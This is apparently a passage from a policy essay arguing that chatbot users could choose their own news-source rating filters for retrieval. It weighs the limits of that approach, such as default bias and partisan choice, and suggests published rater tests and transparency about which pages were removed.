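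Letting users choose their own filters is the most direct answer to the accountability objection. A chatbot could let each person pick a rater, set a threshold or turn the filter off, much as Anthropic lets developers set their own lists for web search. Similarly, the FTC's order forbids the ad agency WPP to impose a list on its clients but lets any client ask for one. User choice works only for retrieval, because all users share the same trained model.

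Letting users choose a rater also leaves the developer with more power than it seems to. If 95% of users never changed the default, the developer would still be deciding for them. Some users who did change it might pick whichever rater favored their own side, so they would control the filter but might get a less accurate chatbot. A developer could reduce that risk by offering only raters that had passed a published test on individual articles, and by showing users which pages their filter had removed from an answer.
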